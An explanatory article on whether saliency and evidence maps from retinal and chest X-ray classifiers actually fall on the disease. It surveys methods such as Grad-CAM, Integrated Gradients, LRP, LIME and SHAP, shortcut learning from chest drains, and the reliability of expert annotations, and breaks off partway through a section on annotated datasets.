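# Do explanation maps for retinal and chest X-ray classifiers show where the disease is?

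## What is an explanation map, and what does it mean for one to localise disease?

An explanation map is an image-sized grid of scores, each estimating how much one region of the image contributed to a classifier's output. In medicine, the classifier is usually a neural network that takes a scan and returns a probability of disease. Software overlays the scores on the scan as colours, commonly red for high and blue for low. A classifier that covers several diseases has a separate map for each, so one chest X-ray can have one map for fluid around the lungs and another for an enlarged heart.

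Two kinds of explanation map are in use. A saliency map is computed after training, from a classifier that was not designed to produce one. An evidence map is part of the classifier's own calculation, which sums or averages the map's values to get the output. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025), a framework by staff of the US Food and Drug Administration, makes a similar distinction between "post-hoc" and "intrinsic" explanations.

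A map localises disease when its high values fall on the region that medical experts mark as diseased. How hard that is depends a good deal on what the disease looks like.

### The images and the signs of disease

A fundus photograph is a colour picture of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Screening programmes use it to look for diabetic retinopathy, the damage that high blood sugar does to the retina's smallest vessels. Bascaran (2023), in *Grading diabetic retinopathy*, traces the main signs to weakened capillary walls. The walls first bulge into microaneurysms, then leak, which causes haemorrhages and leaves hard exudates. According to the Brien Holden Foundation, an eye-care charity, haemorrhages can look like flames, dots or blots. Hard exudates are bright, irregularly shaped fatty deposits.

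Microaneurysms are tiny red spots, most of them between 10 and 100 microns across, according to *Untangling Computer-Aided Diagnostic System for Screening Diabetic Retinopathy*. In *Clinical Validation of Saliency Maps for Understanding Deep Neural Networks in Ophthalmology*, Ayhan, Kümmerle and colleagues (2021) shrank their fundus photographs to 512 by 512 pixels for a network. If a photograph covers about 13 millimetres of retina, which is typical, each pixel spans about 25 microns, and even a large microaneurysm is only about four pixels wide. In *Grading images for diabetic retinopathy*, Jamison, Cushley and colleagues (2023) warn that even an experienced grader can think a photograph looks healthy until a black-and-white view makes a microaneurysm stand out.

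Optical coherence tomography (OCT) uses light to build cross-sections of the retina, showing its layers as stacked bands. One scan of an eye is a volume of many slices, or B-scans; Ayhan and colleagues used volumes of 19 to 73 slices. The two relevant signs on OCT are fluid and drusen. Fluid appears as dark pockets within the retina (intraretinal) or beneath it (subretinal), and it marks the active stage of neovascular age-related macular degeneration, a disease in which abnormal vessels leak under the centre of the retina. Drusen are deposits at the retinal pigment epithelium, a layer under the light-sensitive cells, and they appear on a slice as small bumps in that layer. On fundus photographs, they appear as dull, milky-white spots. Jamison and colleagues note that trainee graders can mistake hard exudates for drusen, although drusen are not a sign of diabetic retinopathy.

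On a chest X-ray, air appears dark, while bone, fluid and metal appear light. *Fleischner Society Glossary of Terms for Thoracic Imaging* (Bankier et al., 2024) gives the standard terms for what radiologists see. A pleural effusion is excess fluid between the two thin membranes that line the lung and the chest wall. A small one blunts the sharp angle where the diaphragm meets the ribs, and a large one whitens the lower chest evenly. A nodule is a roughly round opacity up to 30 millimetres across; anything larger is a mass. A pneumothorax is air between the same two membranes, which lets part or all of the lung collapse. On an upright film, it usually appears as a thin curved line, the edge of the lung, with air on both sides. The line can be hard to find when the patient is lying down.

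Radiologists usually judge cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, by comparing the heart's width with that of the chest, so the sign is a proportion. Every chest X-ray shows the heart, and a map that highlights it will look right for cardiomegaly almost regardless of what the classifier measured there. A blurry map can do well on a target as large as the heart and still be useless for a thin line of pleura or a four-pixel dot.

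### What the classifier learns from

Most of these classifiers learn from image-level labels, which record that a disease is present in an image but not where it is. For chest X-rays, the labels tend to come from radiology reports. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues, 2022) describes two of the large public collections, CheXpert (224,314 images from 65,240 patients) and ChestX-ray14 (112,120 images from 30,805 patients). In both, software extracted the labels from the text of the reports. For fundus photographs, the label is usually a severity grade from 0 (no retinopathy) to 4 (the proliferative stage, with new vessels). Ayhan and colleagues trained their networks on two classes, grade 0 and grades 1 to 4.

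Training works by trial and correction. The network receives an image and returns a probability for each class. A formula called the loss measures how far those probabilities are from the label, and an algorithm then adjusts the network's internal weights a little to make the loss smaller. The usual loss is the cross-entropy. For N images and K classes it is

L = −(1/N) Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log pₙₖ

where pₙₖ is the probability that the network gives to class k for image n, and yₙₖ is 1 if k is the class on the label and 0 if it is not. The zeros remove every term except one, so the loss for a single image is just −log p, with p the probability of the correct class. If a fundus photograph has the label "diseased" and the network returns 0.9 for that class, the loss is 0.11. At 0.5 it is 0.69, and at 0.1 it is 2.30.

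This formula has no term for position. Two networks that return the same probabilities have the same loss, even if one responds to leaking capillaries and the other to a quirk of the camera in the clinic that sees the sickest patients. Relying on any pattern that correlates with the label lowers the loss, whether or not that pattern is the lesion. A network may still come to depend on the lesion, which is often the most reliable pattern available, but this has to be checked after training.

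Training on outlines would supply the missing information, but drawing them takes a lot of labour. Ayhan and colleagues had 92,364 graded fundus photographs for training and internal checks, while the collection they used for lesion outlines had them for only 81 images. For OCT, a retina specialist had graded 3,762 slices, and an ophthalmologist outlined the fluid on 73.

### Why hospitals and researchers display maps anyway

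One reason to show a doctor a map is reassurance, since a map appears to show the grounds for a prediction, while a bare probability gives the doctor nothing to check. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) describes the assumption behind this practice, which is that a reader who sees a heat map beside each prediction will notice when the model has relied on the wrong part of the image. Maps also have a practical use, because a radiologist can confirm or reject a suspected pneumothorax much more easily when its location comes with the alert (Wollek, Graf and colleagues, 2023, *Attention-based Saliency Maps Improve Interpretability of Pneumothorax Classification*).

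Developers also use maps to catch shortcuts, which are patterns that accompany the disease label in the training images but aren't part of the disease. If the map highlights a piece of equipment or writing in the corner of the film, something has gone wrong in training, and the developer can look for the cause.

Maps could also save the time it takes to outline lesions by hand. If a classifier trained only on image-level labels produced maps that fell on the lesions, those maps would supply the outlines.

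These uses require different things of a map. Someone checking whether a classifier relies on a shortcut needs the map to show correctly what the output depends on, and learns most when it highlights something other than the disease. Someone collecting lesion positions needs the map to highlight the disease, however the classifier works. Reassurance requires the most, since a doctor who trusts the classifier because of its map is assuming that the map both shows what the output depends on and highlights the disease.

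### The chest drain: a right answer, a faithful map and a localising map

Doctors often treat a pneumothorax by passing a tube between the ribs to let the air out. On an X-ray, this chest drain appears as a crisp, light tube, far easier to see than the faint edge of a collapsed lung. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) found chest drains in 80% of the pneumothorax images in the ChestX-ray14 test set. A network that detected only drains would therefore match the label on most of those images. It would fail on untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues stress that an untreated pneumothorax can kill, while a treated one is usually benign.

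Some X-rays without pneumothorax also show chest drains. In *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021) found drains in 293 of 2,302 such X-rays from a Munich hospital. Researchers are still studying the problem, and *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) deliberately used training sets in which 75% of the pneumothorax images contained a drain.

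Suppose a classifier responds only to chest drains. It receives an X-ray with a pocket of air at the top of the left lung and a drain lower down, near the ribs. It correctly returns "pneumothorax", and the map is bright along the drain. The map is faithful, meaning that it correctly describes what the output depends on. But it does not localise the disease, because a radiologist would outline the air at the top of the lung, not the drain.

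Changing the X-ray or the method that draws the map gives other combinations, with the same classifier throughout.

| What the X-ray shows | Classifier's output | What the map marks | Right answer? | Faithful map? | Localising map? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax and drain | Pneumothorax | The drain | Yes | Yes | No |
| Pneumothorax and drain | Pneumothorax | The pocket of air | Yes | No | Yes |
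| Pneumothorax and drain | Pneumothorax | The shoulder | Yes | No | No |
| Drain only | Pneumothorax | The drain | No | Yes | No, there is no disease to mark |
| Pneumothorax only | No pneumothorax | The pocket of air | No | No | Yes |

An unfaithful map could still mark the air. The edge of a collapsed lung is a line, and a method that mostly traced lines in the picture would brighten it whether or not it affected the classifier.

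For a hospital, the most dangerous combination is a correct diagnosis with an unfaithful map, one that highlights the air of a pneumothorax when the classifier actually relied on the chest drain. The radiologist sees the bright patch in the right place and reasonably concludes that the classifier relies on signs of the pneumothorax itself. When the next patient has a pneumothorax but no drain, the classifier misses it. A faithful map would have highlighted the drain, which would have been far more useful despite scoring badly against the radiologist's outline. Wollek and colleagues saw maps that marked chest tubes instead of the pneumothorax, and the radiologists in their study reported that the maps helped them judge the model's weaknesses.

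A classifier can still be wrong when its map is both faithful and localising. A better classifier might respond to the pocket of air but return a probability of only 0.4 for pneumothorax. If the cut-off is 0.5, it would miss the pneumothorax even though its map is bright in the right place.

In real X-rays, the tip of a drain often lies inside the pocket of air it is meant to empty, so a map that is bright at the tip may fall within the radiologist's outline. A classifier that relies entirely on the drain would then score as if it had found the disease.

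Lago and colleagues call these two properties fidelity (faithfulness) and plausibility (agreement with human experts), and recommend testing them independently. In their example, a classifier tells sick patients from healthy ones by patient information in the background of the image. A map that highlighted this information would agree poorly with an outline of the tumour but would correctly show what the flawed classifier relies on.

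Localisation and faithfulness need different tests because a radiologist knows where the pneumothorax is but has no special insight into what a network computed. *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (2022) therefore concludes that neither human judgement nor expert outlines can measure faithfulness. Researchers have to experiment on the classifier itself, for instance by erasing the regions that a map marks and measuring how much the output changes.

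Testing localisation requires an expert to mark where the disease is. Radiologists annotate chest X-rays, and ophthalmologists or trained graders annotate retinal images. For DiaRetDB1, the public set of fundus photographs described in *Constructing Benchmark Databases and Protocols for Medical Image Analysis*, four experienced doctors marked the lesions independently. The mark may be an outline, a box or a single point, and researchers score the map against this reference annotation.

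## How are saliency maps computed from a trained classifier?

A saliency method takes a trained classifier and one image and, without changing the classifier's weights, computes a number for each region of the image. Depending on the method, that number is the region's share of the classifier's score, or how much the score changes when the region is altered slightly or removed. The same lesion can have a high value on one of these measures and a value near zero on another.

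The score is the number that the network computes for a class just before converting it into a probability. Most methods explain the score rather than the probability because, in a network whose class probabilities must sum to one, the probability of one class also rises when the scores of the others fall.

### Class activation mapping and Grad-CAM

A convolutional network passes an image through many layers. Each layer slides small filters over the previous layer's output, and each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that are high wherever the filter's pattern occurs. The grids shrink in later layers. Chapagai and colleagues trained DenseNet-121, a common convolutional network, on chest X-rays of 320 by 320 pixels, and its last layers produced 1,024 feature maps of 10 by 10 cells. The network then averages each of these final maps over all its cells (global average pooling),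 multiplies each average by a weight for the class, and sums the results with a constant, the bias.

Let Aₖ(u) be the value of feature map k in cell u, wₖ the weight of that feature map for the class, b the bias and G the number of cells. The score is

z = b + Σₖ wₖ · (1/G) Σᵤ Aₖ(u)

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, swapped the order of the two sums. If one weights the feature maps first, cell by cell, the result is a grid, the class activation map:

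M(u) = Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(u)

Averaging this grid over its cells gives back the score without the bias:

(1/G) Σᵤ M(u) = z − b

If every cell of the map is divided by G, the cells add up exactly to the class score minus its bias. Zhou and colleagues used sums instead of averages and set the bias to zero, so their map added up to the score itself. The network pools first and never computes this map, although it would reach the same score if it computed the map first and then pooled. Some classifiers do compute the map first, and their maps are evidence maps.

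Grad-CAM extends the idea to networks with other kinds of final layers. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, replaced the weight wₖ with a gradient, the rate at which the score changes when a value inside the network changes slightly. They averaged this gradient over the cells of each feature map and kept only the positive part of the weighted sum:

αₖ = (1/G) Σᵤ ∂z/∂Aₖ(u)

L(u) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(u))

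In a network with average pooling and a single linear layer, the gradient is wₖ/G in every cell, so αₖ is also wₖ/G. Grad-CAM is therefore the positive part of the class activation map, divided by G.

For example, a network might have two 2 by 2 feature maps, with weights 1 and −0.5, and a bias of −0.5.

| Cell | Feature map 1 | Feature map 2 | Class activation map | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
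| Top left | 6 | 0 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Top right | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.375 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 3 | −1.5 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 4 | −2 | 0 |
| Average | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.47 |

The score is 1 × 2 − 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 = 0.5. The class activation map averages 1, which is the score minus the bias of −0.5. The Grad-CAM cells add up to 1.875 instead of 1 because Grad-CAM sets negative cells, which are evidence against the disease, to zero.

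Now suppose that another image produces the same feature maps, except that the bottom row of feature map 2 contains 7 and 8. Its score is −0.5. With the usual conversion to a probability, the output falls from 0.62 to 0.38, so the classification changes at a cut-off of 0.5. The Grad-CAM map stays the same because Grad-CAM sets the only cells that differ to zero.

Selvaraju and colleagues discarded negative values because in everyday photographs these tend to belong to other objects. When they kept the negative values, the share of photographs with a wrong class or a badly placed box rose from 59.65% to 74.98%. This reasoning applies poorly to X-rays, where a negative value may mark evidence of health, such as a sharp angle between the diaphragm and the ribs in a map for pleural effusion.

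Chapagai and colleagues checked the equivalence on eight X-rays. After they multiplied Grad-CAM by the number of cells, it matched the class activation map to within 0.0000153, on a scale where the peak was 31.25. They conclude that in such a network the map does not measure the decision independently, because it only shows the location of evidence already added up in the score. A doctor who takes a bright map as a second opinion on a confident score is counting the same evidence twice. The location is still new information, because many different maps have the same average.

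The identity holds for the cells of the grid, not the pixels of the image. Software enlarges the 10 by 10 grid to the size of the X-ray by bilinear interpolation, which fills the space between cell centres with weighted averages. Each cell covers a block of 32 by 32 pixels, far larger than many lesions. In a deep network, a cell's value also depends on pixels well beyond that block, which together make up its receptive field, so the enlarged map shows only roughly which pixels the evidence came from. Zhou and colleagues removed late layers from their networks to get finer grids, in one case 14 by 14 instead of 7 by 7. This improved localisation but usually made classification one or two percentage points worse.

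Grad-CAM still returns a map when the final layers are more complicated, but the map's values no longer sum to any particular quantity. For example, Ayhan and colleagues placed a layer of 512 units between the pooling and the output of their fundus networks. The score in these networks is not a weighted sum of the pooled averages, and Grad-CAM would be a linear approximation to it.

### Gradient methods

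The gradient can also run all the way back to the pixels. It is then the rate at which the score would change if a pixel became slightly brighter, and a single backward pass through the network gives it for every pixel at once. The resulting map has the full resolution of the input. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, justified it by comparison with a linear model, whose weights show directly how much each pixel matters. Near a given image x⁰, the score S is approximately linear:

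S(x) ≈ S(x⁰) + Σᵢ gᵢ (xᵢ − x⁰ᵢ), with gᵢ = ∂S/∂xᵢ at x⁰

Their map shows the size of gᵢ without its sign. A colour image has three gradients per pixel, and they took the largest.

A gradient map measures how sensitive the output is to each pixel, which can differ sharply from how much that pixel contributes to the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a network with one input, f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though the input alone raised the output to 1. In the same way, a large haemorrhage could be missing from a gradient map if it has already raised the classifier's score to a level where small changes in the pixels no longer affect it.

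Gradient maps also look noisy. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, altered a photograph in steps so small that a person could not tell the last version from the first, and the gradient at a single pixel swung sharply along the way. Their remedy, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to the image n times and averages the n gradient maps:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) Σⱼ g(x + εⱼ)

where each εⱼ is a fresh draw of random noise. Noise of 10 to 20% of the image's brightness range worked well on their photographs, and more than 50 copies made little visible difference. Ayhan and colleagues used 256. The case for the method rests on appearance, since Smilkov and colleagues inspected 200 photographs and judged the smoothed maps more coherent. They admit that the scattered pixels may really matter to the network. If so, smoothing makes the map tidier and less faithful.

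#### Input times gradient and Integrated Gradients

In a linear model, a pixel's contribution is its weight times its value. Multiplying the gradient by the pixel value, gᵢxᵢ, extends this to a neural network. Smilkov and colleagues point out that a pixel with value zero then always scores zero. If black has the value zero, the method will tend to miss the dark air of a pneumothorax and the dark fluid on an OCT slice. Many researchers subtract the average brightness before feeding images to the network, which makes mid-grey zero, and the method then misses mid-grey tissue instead.

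Integrated Gradients deals with the plateau by looking at more than one point. It starts from a baseline image x′, usually all black, blends it step by step into the real image, and averages the gradient along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

where F is the network's output. For the one-input network above, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the rest. The average is 0.5, and multiplying by 2 gives 1, exactly the change in the output. This always works out: over all pixels, the values add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. They found that 20 to 300 steps bring the sum within 5% of the correct total. Pixels that match the baseline still get zero, so a black baseline has the same trouble with dark lesions as input times gradient.

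Sundararajan and colleagues tried the method on a network that grades diabetic retinopathy. In the fundus photograph they show, the values cluster on the lesions, positive around the edges and negative inside. They infer that the network focuses on the boundary of a lesion. But if the lesions were dark haemorrhages, the negative values could instead mean that brightening the interior lowers the score, as expected of a network that has learned that haemorrhages are dark. Because the sign shows how brightness affects the score, it doesn't show whether the lesion counts for or against disease.

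Integrated Gradients is appealing partly because it follows from a list of reasonable requirements. The original paper argued that it is the only method of its type to meet them. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers later found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, and it proves uniqueness again under four different sets of requirements. None of these results bears on whether the high values will fall on a lesion.

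#### Guided Backprop

Most convolutional networks contain many ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. The plain gradient flows backwards through a ReLU only if the unit passed on a positive value when the network processed the image. Deconvnet, an older technique, ignores that condition and lets a value flow backwards if the value itself is positive. Guided Backprop applies both conditions, as *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) explains. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced it in *Striving for Simplicity* (2014).

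| Activity of the ReLU | Value arriving on the way back | Plain gradient | Deconvnet | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Guided Backprop produces sharp maps because it keeps only positive influences at every step back through the network. This filtering means that the map is no longer the gradient of the class score, and it can look much the same whichever class is being explained. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, Selvaraju and colleagues got nearly the same Guided Backprop map for both animals. They therefore multiplied it by the enlarged Grad-CAM map, a method called Guided Grad-CAM, which keeps the fine detail only in the region that Grad-CAM highlights.

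### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, set out to split a classifier's output into contributions from single pixels. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the class score and passes it backwards as "relevance", one layer at a time. Each unit distributes the relevance it has received among the units that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed:

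Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₕ aₕwₕⱼ) Rⱼ

Here aᵢ is the activity of unit i, wᵢⱼ is the weight of its connection to unit j in the next layer, and h runs over all the units that feed j. Under the conservation rule, the relevance in each layer, down to the input, adds up to the class score (*What is relevant in a text document?*). For a linear model without a bias, the procedure gives each input a relevance equal to its weight times its value.

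If a unit has relevance 6 and its two inputs contributed 4 and −1, the contributions sum to 3. The inputs therefore receive 4/3 × 6 = 8 and −1/3 × 6 = −2, which still total 6. When positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, the denominator is close to zero and the shares become very large. The ε-rule prevents this by adding a small number to the denominator. With ε = 0.05, the setting that Ayhan and colleagues used, the shares are 7.87 and −1.97, and their total falls slightly, to 5.90.

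The αβ-rule handles positive and negative contributions separately, multiplying the positive shares by α and the negative ones by β, with α − β = 1. At α = 1 and β = 0, the first input gets all 6. At α = 2 and β = 1, the inputs get 12 and −6. All these settings conserve the total but give the first input 6, 8 or 12, so conservation alone doesn't determine how relevance should be divided among the inputs.

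Researchers often use different LRP rules for different layers. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* applied LRP to microscope images of tissue, using the ε-rule for the last layer and an αβ-rule for the convolutional layers. Half of the 14 saliency methods that Ayhan and colleagues compared on retinal images were variants of LRP. Sundararajan and colleagues object that LRP can give different maps for two networks that return the same output for every input. The map then depends on how the network is built as well as what it computes.

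### Occlusion, LIME and SHAP

Other methods alter the image and record how the output changes, without using the network's internal values. The simplest is occlusion, which appeared in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013). Software covers one square of the image, runs the classifier again, records the drop in the score at that position, then moves the square and repeats. Selvaraju and colleagues tried squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide and preferred 35 as a compromise between sharpness and smoothness.

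An occlusion map is easy to interpret because each value comes from an actual experiment on the classifier. However, the network may react to the grey or black square itself, which is unusual in an X-ray, as well as to the loss of what it covers. The map can also miss redundant evidence. If a retina has 30 microaneurysms and any 10 are enough for a diagnosis, covering one changes almost nothing, so the map is dark at every lesion. Occlusion is also slow, since tiling a 320-by-320-pixel image with 32-pixel squares takes 100 runs of the network, and overlapping squares take many more.

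LIME covers many regions at once. It divides the image into superpixels, irregular patches of similar brightness, and hides random combinations of them. It then fits a linear model to the results:

output ≈ β₀ + Σⱼ βⱼsⱼ

where sⱼ is 1 if patch j is visible and 0 if it is hidden. The coefficient βⱼ becomes the value of the whole patch. Chapagai and colleagues used 1,000 random combinations per map and replaced hidden patches with zeros. The outlines in a LIME map come from the division into superpixels, so a neat border around a lesion need not mean that the classifier found the border.

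SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payment among people who earned it together. Each image region's score is the amount by which the classifier's output rises when that region is added, averaged over every possible order of adding the regions one by one to an empty baseline. As with Integrated Gradients, the scores add up to the difference between the outputs for the image and the baseline, but the two methods can give the same region different scores.

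Sundararajan and colleagues compare Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value on the function min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated Gradients assigns the whole rise in output, from 0 to 1, to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller value all along the path from baseline to input. The Shapley value gives each input one half, because the output stays at 0 until both inputs have changed. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective. Two respectable methods could likewise highlight different signs for a classifier that reports a disease only when it detects two signs together.

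There are n! ways to order n regions, so nobody computes exact SHAP values for an image. Chapagai and colleagues approximated them with expected gradients, which averages gradients along paths from many baselines. They used 50 random X-rays as baselines and took 100 samples per map. This version of SHAP is closely related to Integrated Gradients, although people usually group SHAP with LIME. LIME and SHAP still took so much computation that the team ran them on at most 500 X-rays per hospital group.

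### Why transformers need different treatment

A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token, instead of computing a shrinking stack of feature maps. In every layer, an operation called attention updates each token with information from all the others, in proportions that the network calculates separately for each image. An extra token, the class token, also collects information this way, and the final layer computes the score from that token alone. The transformer that Chapagai and colleagues trained, ViT-B/16, had 400 patch tokens in a 20 by 20 grid plus the class token.

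The justification for Grad-CAM does not hold for vision transformers. In a convolutional network with average pooling, every cell of a feature map has the same gradient, so averaging the gradient over the cells loses nothing. In a transformer, the gradient at a patch depends on how much the class token attended to that patch, which varies across the image. Grad-CAM averages or sums these gradients into one weight per channel, which discards much of the information about which patches mattered. The map also has no fixed relation to the classifier's score. Guided Backprop depends on ReLU units, but vision transformers normally use a smoother activation function. Researchers have written versions of LRP that handle attention, but Chapagai and colleagues did not test them.

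They compared Grad-CAM with LIME and SHAP. For each map, they calculated the share of the map's total that fell inside the chest and divided it by the share of the image that the chest occupied. They then used this ratio to rank the findings that the classifier marked as present, and measured how well the different methods' rankings agreed using rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The ranges cover three hospital groups.

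| Methods compared | Vision transformer | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM and SHAP | 0.079 to 0.222 (range includes LIME) | 0.657 to 0.792 |
| Grad-CAM and LIME | 0.079 to 0.222 (range includes SHAP) | 0.063 to 0.454 (range includes SHAP and LIME) |
| LIME and SHAP | 0.508 to 0.615 | 0.063 to 0.454 (range includes Grad-CAM and LIME) |

Chapagai and colleagues used LIME and SHAP as their reference methods on the transformer because Grad-CAM was the outlier there. The choice is reasonable, but agreement between methods is weak evidence that their maps are faithful. LIME was the outlier on the convolutional network, where an exact identity ties Grad-CAM to the score. The comparison is also lenient because it reduces each map to one ratio, which could be the same for two maps that highlight opposite lungs.

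### From raw values to the picture

These methods produce raw numbers, which someone must then turn into a coloured overlay. The choice of how the numbers are mapped to colours can change the picture as much as the choice of method.

The signed values for a pixel's three colour channels are first combined into one. Ayhan and colleagues added them up, which lets opposite signs cancel, while Simonyan and colleagues avoided this by taking the largest magnitude. Any negative values that remain can be shown in a second colour, dropped or made positive. Ayhan and colleagues took absolute values for the gradient methods and the simplest LRP rules. A fundus lesion with a positive edge and a negative interior appears as a filled spot when absolute values are taken and as a ring when negative values are dropped.

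The next step is to rescale each map, usually with the min-max method, which sets the lowest value to 0 and the highest to 1. This discards the overall size of the raw values, so even a healthy image gets a bright red spot somewhere. Multiplying every raw value by 0.01 would leave the picture unchanged. A few extreme pixels can also stretch the scale so much that the rest look nearly the same colour. Smilkov and colleagues found that some maps were almost entirely black unless they capped the values at the 99th percentile.

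Ayhan and colleagues used a more elaborate cap. They rescaled each map so that its average was 1, lowered every value above a threshold τ to τ, and then divided all values by τ. For example, four pixels with values 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 3.6 become 0.03, 0.03, 0.06 and 1 when τ = 3.6, so only one pixel is bright. When τ = 0.2, they become 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1, so half the picture is at full brightness. They made the bright area larger when the network's evidence for the class was stronger. They also tuned its general size by trying 20 settings for each combination of disease, network and method, and keeping the one that agreed best with the ophthalmologists' outlines. Their scores therefore describe the maps at their best, because they chose the settings using the annotations that the maps are supposed to match.

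Smoothing joins scattered dots into patches. Enlarging a coarse grid smooths it automatically, and developers can blur a pixel-level map by replacing each value with the average of its neighbourhood. To compare a map with an outline, researchers often also create a firm boundary by keeping only the values above a threshold. Zhou and colleagues set the threshold at 20% of the map's maximum, and Selvaraju and colleagues set it at 15%. Chapagai and colleagues used Otsu's method, which picks the threshold that best separates each map's values into a high and a low group.

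Many published maps are averages of several maps. Chapagai and colleagues averaged the transformer's Grad-CAM maps for each X-ray and its mirror image. Ayhan and colleagues averaged the maps of five networks that differed only in the random elements of their training and, for fundus photographs, in which part of the data they trained on. The five ResNet50 networks for diabetic retinopathy were all 84 to 86% accurate on photographs from other collections. But on one photograph, two of the networks' maps marked a soft exudate (a pale, fluffy patch in the retina) that the other three did not, and one of those three also left out the haemorrhages nearby. The average map showed all of these lesions, even though some of the individual maps did not.

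## Who marks the lesions, and how reliable are the marks?

A reference annotation records where an expert believes the disease is. The expert often has only the image to judge from, so the annotation can be wrong. Its form also limits what researchers can use it to test.

### Outlines, boxes, points and ratings

An outline encloses every pixel that the expert considers diseased. Only an outline lets researchers test whether a map covers a whole lesion and stops at its edge. The expert has to choose an edge even where the disease has none, as with oedema, fluid that spreads through the lung tissue. Slight errors matter more for small lesions. If a microaneurysm is four pixels wide, an outline drawn one pixel too far out on every side makes it six pixels wide and more than doubles its area.

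A box is quicker to draw, since the expert only places two opposite corners. It suits compact findings such as nodules, but a box around a long, slanting finding contains mostly healthy tissue. If the air of a pneumothorax forms a strip 14 centimetres long and 1 centimetre wide, at 45 degrees to the edge of the film, the smallest upright box around it measures 10.6 by 10.6 centimetres. The air fills only an eighth of that box, so a map's brightest spot could fall on normal lung and still be inside it.

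An expert can mark a lesion with a single point, which takes one click. The point shows where the expert would direct a colleague's attention, and two experts who outline a lesion differently may still agree on that. But a point has no size, so it cannot show whether a map highlights too large or too small an area.

An expert can also rate the finished heat map instead of drawing the lesion. Ghulam, Mittal and Ukwatta (2026) tried this in *Cross-modal triage network*, using a network that sorts chest X-rays by urgency. The network takes each X-ray and the referring doctor's note as input, and its heat maps show how much attention it gave to each cell of an 8 by 8 grid. A radiologist rated 116 of these maps from 1 (the bright area is on unrelated anatomy or equipment) to 5 (the bright area is centred precisely on the disease). Sixty-three maps (54.3%) got a 4 or 5, which the study counted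 as clinically acceptable. Another 31 got a 1, mostly because the bright area was on pacemaker leads or other hardware.

A radiologist rating a map can consider things that an overlap score leaves out, such as whether a small spill into neighbouring tissue would matter to a doctor. But a bright patch on the map may sway the radiologist's decision about where the disease is. Ratings are also hard to reuse. Researchers can score any number of maps against one outline, but each new method needs new ratings, and a new colour scheme may need them too. Ghulam and colleagues had 12 cases rated again in stronger colours after their radiologist gave feedback on readability, and only four were judged acceptable.

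The study had one rater, a radiologist who was also one of its three authors, so it doesn't show how closely a second radiologist would have agreed. The same radiologist graded the urgency of 100 X-rays, and these grades hardly matched the ones that software had derived from the written reports. The weighted kappa was 0.10, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With only one reader, we can't tell whether the disagreement came from the software's grades or the radiologist's.

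### Who annotated the chest X-rays

Only a small part of ChestX-ray14 has boxes. Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, counts 984 boxes on 880 images, covering eight of the collection's 14 findings. A single radiologist drew each box after seeing the keyword that software had extracted from the report. The radiologist was therefore locating a finding, such as an effusion, whose presence seemed already settled. If the software had misread the report, this procedure would encourage the radiologist to box something anyway.

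Such misreadings are common enough to matter. Qiu cites a radiologist's review of about 700 images from ChestX-ray14 and one other collection. The share of positive labels that were correct was mostly 10 to 30 percentage points lower than the collection's documentation states. ChestX-ray14 has only one set of boxes, so researchers can't find doubtful boxes by comparing two sets.

CheXlocalize adds outlines of ten findings to the validation and test images of CheXpert. Two radiologists, with 18 and 27 years of experience, drew the reference outlines. Three others, certified in Vietnam and with 9 to 18 years of experience, followed the same instructions to outline the findings on the test images. The human benchmark is the second group's score against the first group's outlines. Both groups knew from the image-level labels which findings were present, so the benchmark measures only how well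 experts agree on where a finding is. The second group also marked each finding with a point, which researchers can compare with the brightest point of a map.

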